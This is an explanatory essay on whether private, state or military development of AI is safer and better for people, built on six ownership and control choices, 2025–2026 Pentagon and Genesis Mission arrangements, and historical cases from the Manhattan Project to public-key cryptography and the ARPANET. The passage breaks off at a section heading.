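# Private or Military Development of AI: Effects on Safety and Human Welfare

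## The ways AI can be owned, funded and directed

Companies, civilian agencies and armed forces have all developed artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to reason, learn and use language. As of late 2026, companies build the strongest general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and governments mostly buy from them. Some writers and officials want states to play a far larger role, up to running development themselves. Others expect that to make AI more dangerous or to keep its benefits from most people. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

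There is no single answer to whether private or military development of AI is safer and better for people, because each term covers several decisions. A defence ministry can fund research that anyone may read, a company can own a factory whose products it must keep secret, and soldiers can fill in travel forms with a chatbot first built for the public. A proposal to bring AI "under government control" might therefore change any or all of six things: who pays, who owns the system, who sets its goals, who may use it, whether the work is secret, and how many rival projects exist. A civilian agency can differ from an army on most of these, which is a good reason to distinguish "government" from "military" development.

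### Six separate choices

Funding is the easiest of these to trace, but it does not always show who directs the research. In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department, paid for a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of public support for computing, reports that about a third of the project's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. The professors largely set the research agenda themselves.

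Ownership means legal title to a company, its computers and its model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model. Nationalisation means that a state takes that legal title. However, a company's owners do not always direct its work. Lockheed, a company listed on the stock exchange, built the F-117 stealth aircraft for the US Air Force, which chose its purpose, bought every one, and did not admit that the aircraft existed until 1988.

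Whoever sets the goals decides what a system is for and what it will refuse to do. A state can gain much of this control without fully taking over a company, through contracts, orders, security rules or part-ownership, which is usually called soft nationalisation. A large customer can also influence these decisions. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One such request falls well short of control, but it does show what a military customer prefers.

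An AI system may be available to everyone or only to a few hundred people with security clearances. One line of models can serve both public and restricted users. OpenAI, for example, offers ChatGPT to the public and a separate version to Pentagon staff. Systems also differ in how secret they are. Classification is a legal restriction on information that a state considers sensitive, and disclosing that information is punishable. Companies keep secrets too, but they can choose to publish their own, while a contractor with a clearance cannot choose to publish classified information.

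The number of projects can also vary. A national project is one state-directed effort that absorbs or replaces a country's competing frontier AI developers. A state can also own developers that compete with each other. Since 1952, for example, the US government has owned two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, that compete in designing nuclear weapons. A national project would end rivalry only within that country, since other countries could still run their own projects.

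| Example | Who pays | Who owns | Who sets the goals | Who may use it | Secrecy | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini models | Customers, advertisers, investors | Shareholders of a listed company | Management | The public and paying customers | Trade secrets | Several, at home and abroad |
| OpenAI's work for the Pentagon | The Pentagon | OpenAI keeps its models | Company and customer, by contract | Military staff | Partly classified | Several other suppliers |
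| NASA's Apollo programme | Taxpayers | NASA; contractors built the craft | President, Congress and NASA | NASA, with scientific results for all | Mostly open | One, in the Soviet Union |
| Genesis Mission | Taxpayers and companies | Mixed | US Department of Energy | Vetted researchers | Mixed | Leaves company projects in place |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | Taxpayers | US Air Force; Lockheed built it | US Air Force | US Air Force | Classified until 1988 | One American competitor at the design stage |
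| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company | Private backers and customers | Private owners | Management, within state rules | Anyone; it publishes model weights | Low for finished models | Many, at home and abroad |

Shareholders own both Lockheed and Google, but the firms' projects can differ in who chose the goals, who may use the product and who may know about it. Lockheed's F-117 was developed in a military programme, which armed forces or a defence ministry fund and direct, usually under secrecy rules. OpenAI's work for the Pentagon fits that description only in part, because OpenAI trains its main models for a general market and adapts them afterwards. Apollo was a huge state programme run by a civilian agency, largely in public view, but it was still a race with the Soviet Union.

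### The Genesis Mission

The closest equivalent to Apollo in AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Members of the administration compared its scale with that of Apollo and of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (McKenzie, 2025). *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order itself, sets out a much looser arrangement than either. The Secretary of Energy runs a shared computing platform. Scientists are to use it to train models for particular fields and to have AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) test hypotheses and automate research. The Secretary also draws up a list of at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The declared goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering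 within a decade.

Genesis is a civilian state programme and not a national project, because the order doesn't take over or close any AI company. The programme depends on these companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which compete with one another for customers, among the signatories.

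Funding for the Genesis Mission is just as mixed. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies promised that amount in October 2026, including $1 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The federal and company figures can't simply be added together, because computing credits are valued at the seller's price and probably cost the seller less than cash would. Companies also receive support from the mission. Wilkinson found that more companies took part in the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did.

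By October the Genesis Mission's portfolio had reached 297 projects. The latest, listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), include a digital twin of a fusion device and a fivefold larger database of RNA structures, which could help engineer hardier crops. It is disputed whether the mission is funded with new money or existing science funding under a new name. In an interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, mission leader Darío Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

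Even this programme has military ties. The Department of Energy (2026) said its consortium included all 17 of its national laboratories, 41 outside organisations, and five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Classification rules apply on the platform where the material requires them. The order also leaves the Secretary to write the policy on who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments, and much of the public's return will depend on that policy.

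### Chinese developers

China's leading AI developers look more like competing businesses than a national project, though Americans who argue for a national project often treat China as if it already had one. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot raised money from private investors, and Alibaba is a listed retail and cloud-computing company. They compete for users and staff, and they have published the weights of many of their best models, which makes their finished models more open than those of most American rivals.

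Chinese AI companies still have ties to the state. Since 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. City governments' investment funds have bought stakes in some developers, and a state-backed body holds 1 per cent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with a board seat. On the six scales, Chinese AI is mostly privately funded and owned, split among multiple projects, and under more state influence over its goals than American AI. The Chinese state has strong means of merging these companies into one effort, but a proposal that rests on a single Chinese project needs evidence that one exists.

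### How companies came to build AI

AI began with a small amount of private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM lent it credibility. IBM then lost interest. According to the National Research Council, an internal IBM report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. By then the military was already funding AI research. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful AI program.

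ARPA opened an office for information processing in 1962 and supplied most of the nation's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified the spending by citing the military's need for better command-and-control systems, but he defined AI so broadly that for ten or fifteen years researchers felt essentially free from pressure to produce immediate applications. Over time the agency moved towards applied military work.

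The Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993, was the large example of that later style. It spent about $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI, and tied the research to demonstrations such as a self-driving land vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that even the programme's veterans disagree about its goals and achievements. DARPA commissioned that history, but the historians spent months arguing with the agency's contractors over who would control the findings, lost their funding before they finished, and got more and better documents from former employees' garages and attics than from DARPA. They saw no sign of a cover-up. Officials could not understand why anyone wanted the files, which suggests that a state programme can be hard to examine afterwards even when nobody is trying to hide it.

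AI development moved to industry in the 2010s without any government deciding that it should. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network (a program that learns from examples) run on graphics chips. Google hired the team within months and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Neural networks improved with more data and computing, and technology companies had both, as well as the income to buy more. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019, largely to raise money for computing.

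Some people expected private control of AI to be temporary. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first. Tomasik argued that because AI affects national security, no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely, and expected the US military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point, unless it was already ahead in secret. The Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, showed what the US government could do when it tried. Tomasik allowed that private work might escape government control if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if the developers hid or moved to a country that would shelter them.

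None of the three describes what happened. Developers worked in the United States, announced their progress, and found the government willing to become a customer. Tomasik's weaker forecast, that governments would at least partner closely with Google, has been much more accurate. His stronger forecast had no date and could still come true.

### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The sums are small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies each spend on data centres.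 They can pay for adapting frontier models for military work, but hardly for creating them.

The military has since widened its buying. In May 2026 the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was absent after a dispute over limits on military use. For unclassified work, staff use an internal portal called GenAI.mil. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million users by July. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

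Public records cannot rule out that the Pentagon has a secret model better than the commercial ones, but officials' statements make it unlikely. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, because the leading supplier changes every month and the military might have been left with a model that had fallen behind. A department with its own frontier model would have little reason to worry about this. Another official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could do in twenty minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to email. This is one person's estimate and covers only unclassified systems, but it is consistent with the military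 getting its AI from companies, some of it late.

### The outcomes to compare

Judging any change to this arrangement requires looking at its effects on five outcomes. The first is accidents and misaligned behaviour. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and failures range from a faulty answer to a system that people can no longer control. The second is misuse, in which somebody deliberately causes harm with a working system, such as by making a biological weapon. The third is war, which covers conflict between states that AI causes or worsens, including an attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. The fourth is power concentration, in which a small group in a government or company gains control that others can no longer check. The fifth is the spread of benefits, or who gets the medicines, income and knowledge that AI produces. These benefits include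 spillovers, which are gains that reach people who did not pay for the research.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated a US national project against private development with light regulation:

| Risk | US national project | Private development, light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | High | High |
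| Misuse | Low | High |
| War | High | Mid |
| Lasting bad regime ("lock-in") | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, not measurements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI altogether. The top row matters most for the choice between private and state development. If the danger of losing control is equally high either way, a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and tyranny, and whether that is better depends on how likely one thinks each is. Someone who believes a single project would use its lead to slow down and test would lower its rating for loss of control and might reach the opposite verdict. Barnett and Scher also count fast economic benefit in favour of private development, though their table doesn't rate benefits.

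Most people who argue about who should direct frontier AI fall into two broad camps. Some want the state to direct it because they think it is too dangerous for competing companies to build and sell. Others want companies to keep building it under public rules because they fear secrecy and a government monopoly more than they fear the market. Supporters of state direction disagree about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and supporters of private development disagree about how strict the rules should be. Barnett and Scher belong to neither camp because they consider both approaches unacceptably dangerous.

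## What past technologies show, and what might have happened otherwise

Both camps argue from history. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others cite the Moon landings, the internet or the spread of electricity, and draw different conclusions. All of these arguments depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, anyone who credits the US Army with the atomic bomb is also claiming that without the Army it would have come later or not at all.

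Claims about what might have happened otherwise can reasonably be tested, even though nobody can observe the alternative. The first step is to name the one thing that changes, such as a project's owner or its secrecy. The second is to trace who would have acted differently and what that would have led to. The third is to ask what else would have changed, because an army project handed to a company loses its budget and legal powers as well as its military leadership. The last is to look for a case where people took both routes. A real comparison is much stronger evidence than an imagined one, but good ones are rare, and most of the famous histories lack them.

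### State direction and the atomic bomb

All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, which *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls "something of a natural experiment". Every one of them did so through the state, so the comparison doesn't show whether a company would have been slower. Germany had a secret project in its war office by April 1939, and Japan had about 100 researchers, yet only the United States finished before the war ended, so state direction is not enough to ensure success.

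The state directed the American bomb programme throughout, but work was slow for the first three years and fast for the next three. A badly run government committee was in charge at first. In 1941 its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He then alerted the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two pressed Washington for a much larger effort. By Ord's count, the American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three.

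Military control alone did not make the atomic bomb project move quickly. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, describes how the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction in mid-1942, partly for security and partly because it knew how to build. The first officer in command, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying the main site in Tennessee. Leslie Groves replaced him in September and secured the land within two days. Both men worked for the same army under the same secrecy, but Groves acted with more urgency and had the authority to demand scarce materials. A civilian agency with the president's backing might have had both.

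Secrecy did help Groves. The Department of Energy calls it "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. They were also in a hurry, so they skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build to test a process. At the plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, the coils short-circuited in late 1943 and Groves had to shut down the first unit. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. It is hard to say whether skipping the pilot plants saved time overall, but a project with less money might not have survived taking that risk.

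Secrecy also preserved mistakes. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a reactor material. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found their error and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. For two years the Americans overlooked the kind of uranium bomb that would work, one that uses fast neutrons, until the British explained it. A closed AI project would probably keep some faults, including safety faults, that outsiders would have caught.

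### Dissent, and the decision to carry on

Fear of a German bomb drove the American bomb project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence to support this, and that at about the same time the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not leading to a bomb. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite doubts remained. By June Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November the scientific head of a mission searching captured German laboratories concluded that there was no German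 bomb, but the Americans continued their project with Japan as the target.

Only one scientist is known to have left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, for this reason. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* says that he asked to leave in late 1944 and that security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that its dates were wrong, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, who was in Poland. Rotblat published this account forty years later, and Wellerstein refers readers to a biography that discusses other possible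 motives.

Rotblat also asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers, but he thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* attributes much of their staying to inertia. Nearly all of these motives would have existed without secrecy, so an open project would probably have continued too. A private one might also have continued, since a company that close to a working product would have had its own reasons to finish.

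Secrecy had a clearer effect on who could take part in the argument. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory in June 1945, asked for the bomb to be demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It forecast that using the bomb on Japan without warning would start an arms race, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, with help from spies. A military censor changed some of the report's wording and inked out one sentence. The report still reached officials, but four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised against its proposal. Secrecy was therefore not the only reason the proposal failed, but it kept the question from the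 public and most of Congress.

A petition by the physicist Leo Szilard fared worse. It asked the United States to publish its surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition passed from hand to hand until Groves sent it on in August, when an assistant filed it as secret. President Truman never saw it. Military authorities stopped people from circulating it at the Tennessee site, on the grounds that it implied a usable weapon existed. Groves had also told each worker only what the job required, so many did not know they were building a bomb and had little chance to object. According to Ord, Groves later dismissed many of the signers.

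Military development did not require all of this. British scientists were already advising on how to use the weapon in 1941, when President Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not. A memo in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* records how Oppenheimer tried in 1943 to find a compromise on what staff at Los Alamos could know. A state programme can keep secrets from its enemies and still let its own scientists argue about policy, but its rules have to explicitly allow it.

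### A bomb built by a private company

In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its Pentagon contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and on AI deciding by itself to kill people, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) observes that Anthropic and others had themselves spent years likening AI to nuclear weapons, which an elected government has a better claim to control than a company does.

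Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gives the fullest version of the story in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026). He imagines Truman taking a telephone call in 1945 from Oppenheimer, who heads the "McBombalds Corporation", a maker of drive-through fast food and weapons. McBombalds has two atomic bombs ready but will not let Truman use them on Japanese cities. It offers a public demonstration, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, and keeps its own arsenal. Torenberg argues that anyone who objects to government control of such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves the power more.

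Torenberg's firm has an interest in the answer because it has invested in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and runs an "American Dynamism" fund for companies that serve the national interest, including defence suppliers. The fund's head told Hoffman that he could not imagine putting himself in the position of Anthropic's chief executive (*Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, 2026). The argument should still be tested on its merits.

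If a private company had owned the atomic bomb, much else would have been different too, because the Manhattan Project depended on powers that only a state had. It could claim scarce wartime materials ahead of other users, and when copper ran short it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. The bomb also had no commercial use, so the government was its only possible customer. A company that wanted to build it alone would have needed the government's money and permission from the beginning, and the government would have set its terms then.

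DuPont, a real company that built much of the bomb programme, behaved very differently from McBombalds. The chemicals and explosives firm designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington state that made plutonium. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a page from the Department of Energy's historians, records that the firm had been accused of profiteering after the First World War and accepted a fee of one dollar. The government received all patents and in return covered any losses or liabilities. DuPont insisted on complete control of the engineering but did not claim the right to decide how the weapon should be used, and it withdrew after the war although the government pleaded with it to stay.

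DuPont's independence made a technical difference. The physicist Eugene Wigner had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes and, as Weinberg (2004) recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, thought the company needlessly slow. DuPont's engineers built in about 2,000. When the reactor started up, it produced a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons and suppressed the reaction. According to a letter in the same *Physics Today* exchange, the reactor needed about 1,950 tubes to reach steady power. A private contractor's habit of leaving a margin had rescued a rushed military programme. The contract had removed both the profit and the risk of loss, so the market doesn't deserve the credit, but the case does show the value of letting engineers resist pressure from above.

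The analogy with AI fails at an important point, because Truman has no other supplier in the story, while the Pentagon could turn to several of Anthropic's competitors, and did. A refusal does the state much less harm when it can buy something similar elsewhere. The analogy would be stronger if one company moved far ahead of the others with a system that could decide a war, and Torenberg's argument is explicitly about AI that powerful. Wiblin (2026) replies that a government which really believed it faced private nuclear weapons would regulate the whole industry and stop designs from leaking, and would not single out one firm over a contract. This is a fair point about the Pentagon's motives, but it doesn't settle what a government should do if the belief were true.

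The demonstration before foreign observers that McBombalds offers is almost exactly what Franck and colleagues asked for in 1945 from inside the state's own project. Scientists raised the same objection in both histories, but they had the power to insist only in the imaginary one. Such a veto could be a danger or a safeguard, depending on how far one trusts the people who hold it. It could also belong to someone other than a president or a company board. In 1946 Congress took the bomb programme away from the Army and gave it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

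### A discovery made twice

Public-key cryptography is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because a secret agency and researchers working openly solved the same problem a few years apart. Two people who want to exchange coded messages normally have to share a secret key first, and delivering keys safely is slow and expensive. In a public-key system, anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can open it.

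James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. GCHQ is a civilian body, although it serves the armed forces. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Recovering the message requires the two primes, and working them out from a large enough *N* was far beyond the computers of the time. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others could overhear.

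None of them could publish. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently worked out the idea at Stanford University. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then found RSA, a system that includes Cocks's method as a special case.

| Step | GCHQ, in secret | Universities, in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of a public key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| System based on prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
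| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Public knowledge of the work | 1997 | 1976 to 1977 |

GCHQ was two to six years ahead at each step and apparently did little with its lead. Computers were slow, and the agency already had ways of delivering keys. The published versions attracted hundreds of researchers, who looked for weaknesses, made improvements and found new uses such as digital signatures. Web browsers began using them to protect card payments in the mid-1990s, and most people who shop or bank online have depended on them since. GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

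If GCHQ had published Cocks's method at once, the public would have had it about four years sooner, though most of its uses would still have had to wait for cheap computers and the web. The public nearly lost much more in 1977, when an employee of the US National Security Agency warned a professional society that publishing such research might break arms-export law. Hellman presented his group's papers anyway, with Stanford's support. Had the warning worked, the public might have waited decades. The harm that secrecy does to the public depends largely on whether outsiders can make the same discovery. The outside researchers who rediscovered Cocks's method needed little equipment or money beyond their university salaries, but repeating a secret advance in frontier AI might require billions of dollars of computing.

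This comparison is between secret and open research, and it provides little evidence about private versus state funding. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, supported the work at both universities, and the US Navy's research office helped pay for RSA. Private ownership also brought a restriction, since a patent limited the use of RSA in the United States until 2000.

### Reactors and the navy

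Military choices can also outlast the military's involvement. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that the US Navy largely decided how the world's civilian nuclear plants would work. Around 1950 the navy's reactor programme under Hyman Rickover chose light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, because they were compact enough for a submarine. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier, and the plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. American manufacturers then sold light-water plants at a loss to win the market. Each new plant added experience and made the next less risky to order, so rival designs never caught up, an effect economists call lock-in. Light-water designs now make up well over four-fifths of the world's nuclear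 capacity.

Cowan thought that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have proved as good as light-water reactors, or better, with the same early investment. Britain built gas-cooled reactors from the 1950s, but one of its second-generation stations, Dungeness B, took about eighteen years to supply any electricity, and the country later ordered a light-water plant. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. These setbacks suggest that light water won partly on merit, not only because a navy had picked it. But Canada built heavy-water reactors that worked well, and sold some abroad.

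These cases cannot settle the matter, because light water already had the lead in experience that Cowan's theory describes by the time Britain and France switched. Even without Rickover and the navy's choice of light water, military needs would still have shaped the nuclear industry. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which was available because the United States had built plants to enrich it for bombs, and Britain's first gas-cooled reactors also made plutonium for weapons. The industry wouldn't necessarily have been safer either, since the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was a graphite design.

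Military origins may also have hurt nuclear power by making people distrust it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that this distrust arose because people associated nuclear power with bombs, and that a secret military AGI project would arouse similar suspicion. High costs and accidents also turned people against nuclear power, so the association with bombs is probably only part of the explanation. For AI, Cowan's argument implies that the first large customer's preferences can become everyone's standard, but so far the armed forces have not been that customer for frontier AI.

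### From the ARPANET to the internet

Both sides cite the internet as an example. ARPA paid for its ancestor, the ARPANET, which joined four research sites in 1969, and a private contractor built the equipment. The work was unclassified, and researchers published their technical proposals in a series called Requests for Comments. In the early 1970s ARPA offered the network to the telephone company AT&T, which declined. In 1983 the ARPANET adopted the rules for exchanging data that the internet still uses, and the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network. The National Science Foundation then built a larger network for universities, gradually opened it to commercial traffic and left the business to private companies in 1995.

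Some kind of computer network would surely have appeared without ARPA. In the 1960s, Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at a civilian British laboratory independently thought of the central technique, which cuts messages into small packets that travel separately. But without ARPA, the network might not have been open to everyone. IBM and Digital Equipment sold networks in the 1970s that mainly connected their own machines. France's state telephone service ran Minitel, which reached millions of homes in the 1980s but stayed under central control and closed in 2012. The ARPANET, which was built with defence money, led to an open network. Its designers could publish their rules and let anyone use them free of charge, and that seems to have mattered more than who paid.

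People who cite the internet in favour of military AI development therefore need to show that such a programme would resemble the ARPANET and not the Manhattan Project. Both had military funding, but on the ARPANET a graduate student wrote specifications and sent them to anyone who asked, which Los Alamos would never have allowed.

### Electricity, computing and radio

Electricity and computing count against Tomasik's argument that no competent military would leave a technology as important as AI in private hands. Modern armies depend on both, yet armed forces have not taken over the power or computer industries. Britain and France did nationalise electricity supply in the 1940s, but for economic reasons and under civilian bodies. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and in 1962 the American government bought almost every integrated circuit that American firms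 made. But the government remained only a customer, and commercial buyers soon bought more circuits than it did.

Governments could accept this because they only had to guard the last steps in making a weapon. A bomber needs electricity and chips, but an enemy who has both still cannot copy the bomber without its plans. Whether frontier AI fits this pattern depends on how much a military has to add to a general model to turn it into a weapon. If most of the military capability comes from secret data, tools and training, the state can buy the model and guard those additions. If the model can plan an attack or design a weapon without them, its weights need protection, and the case for state control is much stronger.

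When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the navy took control of private radio stations and shut down amateur ones. It also protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits, which let them combine inventions that rival companies had kept from each other. After the war the navy asked Congress to make its control permanent. Congress refused, the stations went back to their owners in 1920, and commercial broadcasting took off within months. The navy had wanted radio for messages between ships and stations, and might well have neglected entertainment. But the success of the BBC, which became a public corporation in 1927, suggests that broadcasting did not need private ownership.

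### Apollo and the other Moon programme

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI because it was civilian and public. They note that the two projects took similar shares of national income at their height. NASA launched its rockets on live television. When a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, Congress held public hearings within weeks, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft.

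The Soviet Union also tried to reach the Moon, but its programme was secret and split between rival design bureaus, whose chiefs quarrelled over engines and money. Its N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and officials denied until the late 1980s that they had been racing at all. Secrecy alone does not explain the failure, because the Soviet programme also started later, had less money and skipped full ground tests of the rocket's first stage. American openness may have owed as much to a free press as to NASA's civilian status. Still, the United States won with an open programme against a rival that gained no visible advantage from secrecy.

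Apollo is a weaker model for spreading the benefits of AI. It had one goal that anybody could check, and the government largely stopped once NASA had met it. Chessen and Martell want AI in schools, clinics and small businesses, a much broader goal than landing on the Moon. Apollo was also a race from the start, even though it was civilian, so a civilian AI project would not necessarily calm the rivalry with China as they hope.

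### Why famous cases mislead

A list of successful state or private projects is poor evidence of how likely either kind is to succeed, because failures are easily forgotten. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. States also directed the German uranium project and the Soviet N1 moon rocket, but those failed and nobody proposes repeating them. Advocates of a national AI project also say little about Japan's Fifth Generation project, although it was about AI itself. Japan's trade ministry launched it in 1982 with the country's leading electronics firms to build computers that could reason. It ended a decade later without reaching its main goals, and ordinary commercial machines had overtaken its special hardware. Private failures are even easier to forget, since most bankrupt companies leave no official history.

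Famous projects also had clearer tasks than AI developers do. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, written by a serving general and a think-tank scholar, argues for a large Army role but accepts that AI rests on known mathematics and needs a wide network of firms more than secluded scientists. It proposes that the Army help build and guard data centres. This is much closer to what armies have done for railways and canals than to the single secret laboratory that the title suggests.

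Across these cases, secrecy has had more consistent effects than ownership. Secrecy limited who could object at Los Alamos and who could use GCHQ's discovery, whereas state money produced both the secret bomb project and the open ARPANET. State control of AI could therefore do more or less harm depending on whether the government also classifies the work.

The most relevant precedents may be projects that changed hands partway through, because a government that nationalised frontier AI now would be taking over working companies with staff, customers and foreign rivals, rather than starting a new project. When the Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942, the first months brought disputes and delay until Groves arrived. Congress made the navy give radio back after three years. The ARPANET passed to civilians without much trouble, but its designs were already public and its staff could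 keep doing the same work. An AI takeover that moved researchers into secure facilities would have neither advantage, and some of the best researchers might leave.

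## What ownership studies and military safety records show

Famous projects are too few and too different from each other to show whether ownership affects safety. Ordinary facilities make a better test because the United States has thousands of power stations, hospitals and waterworks that do much the same jobs under different owners. Economists also have a theory of how those owners should differ. There is no similarly large sample of military programmes, but several have handled very dangerous technology for decades and have long records of what went wrong.

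### Why companies cut too much and officials too little

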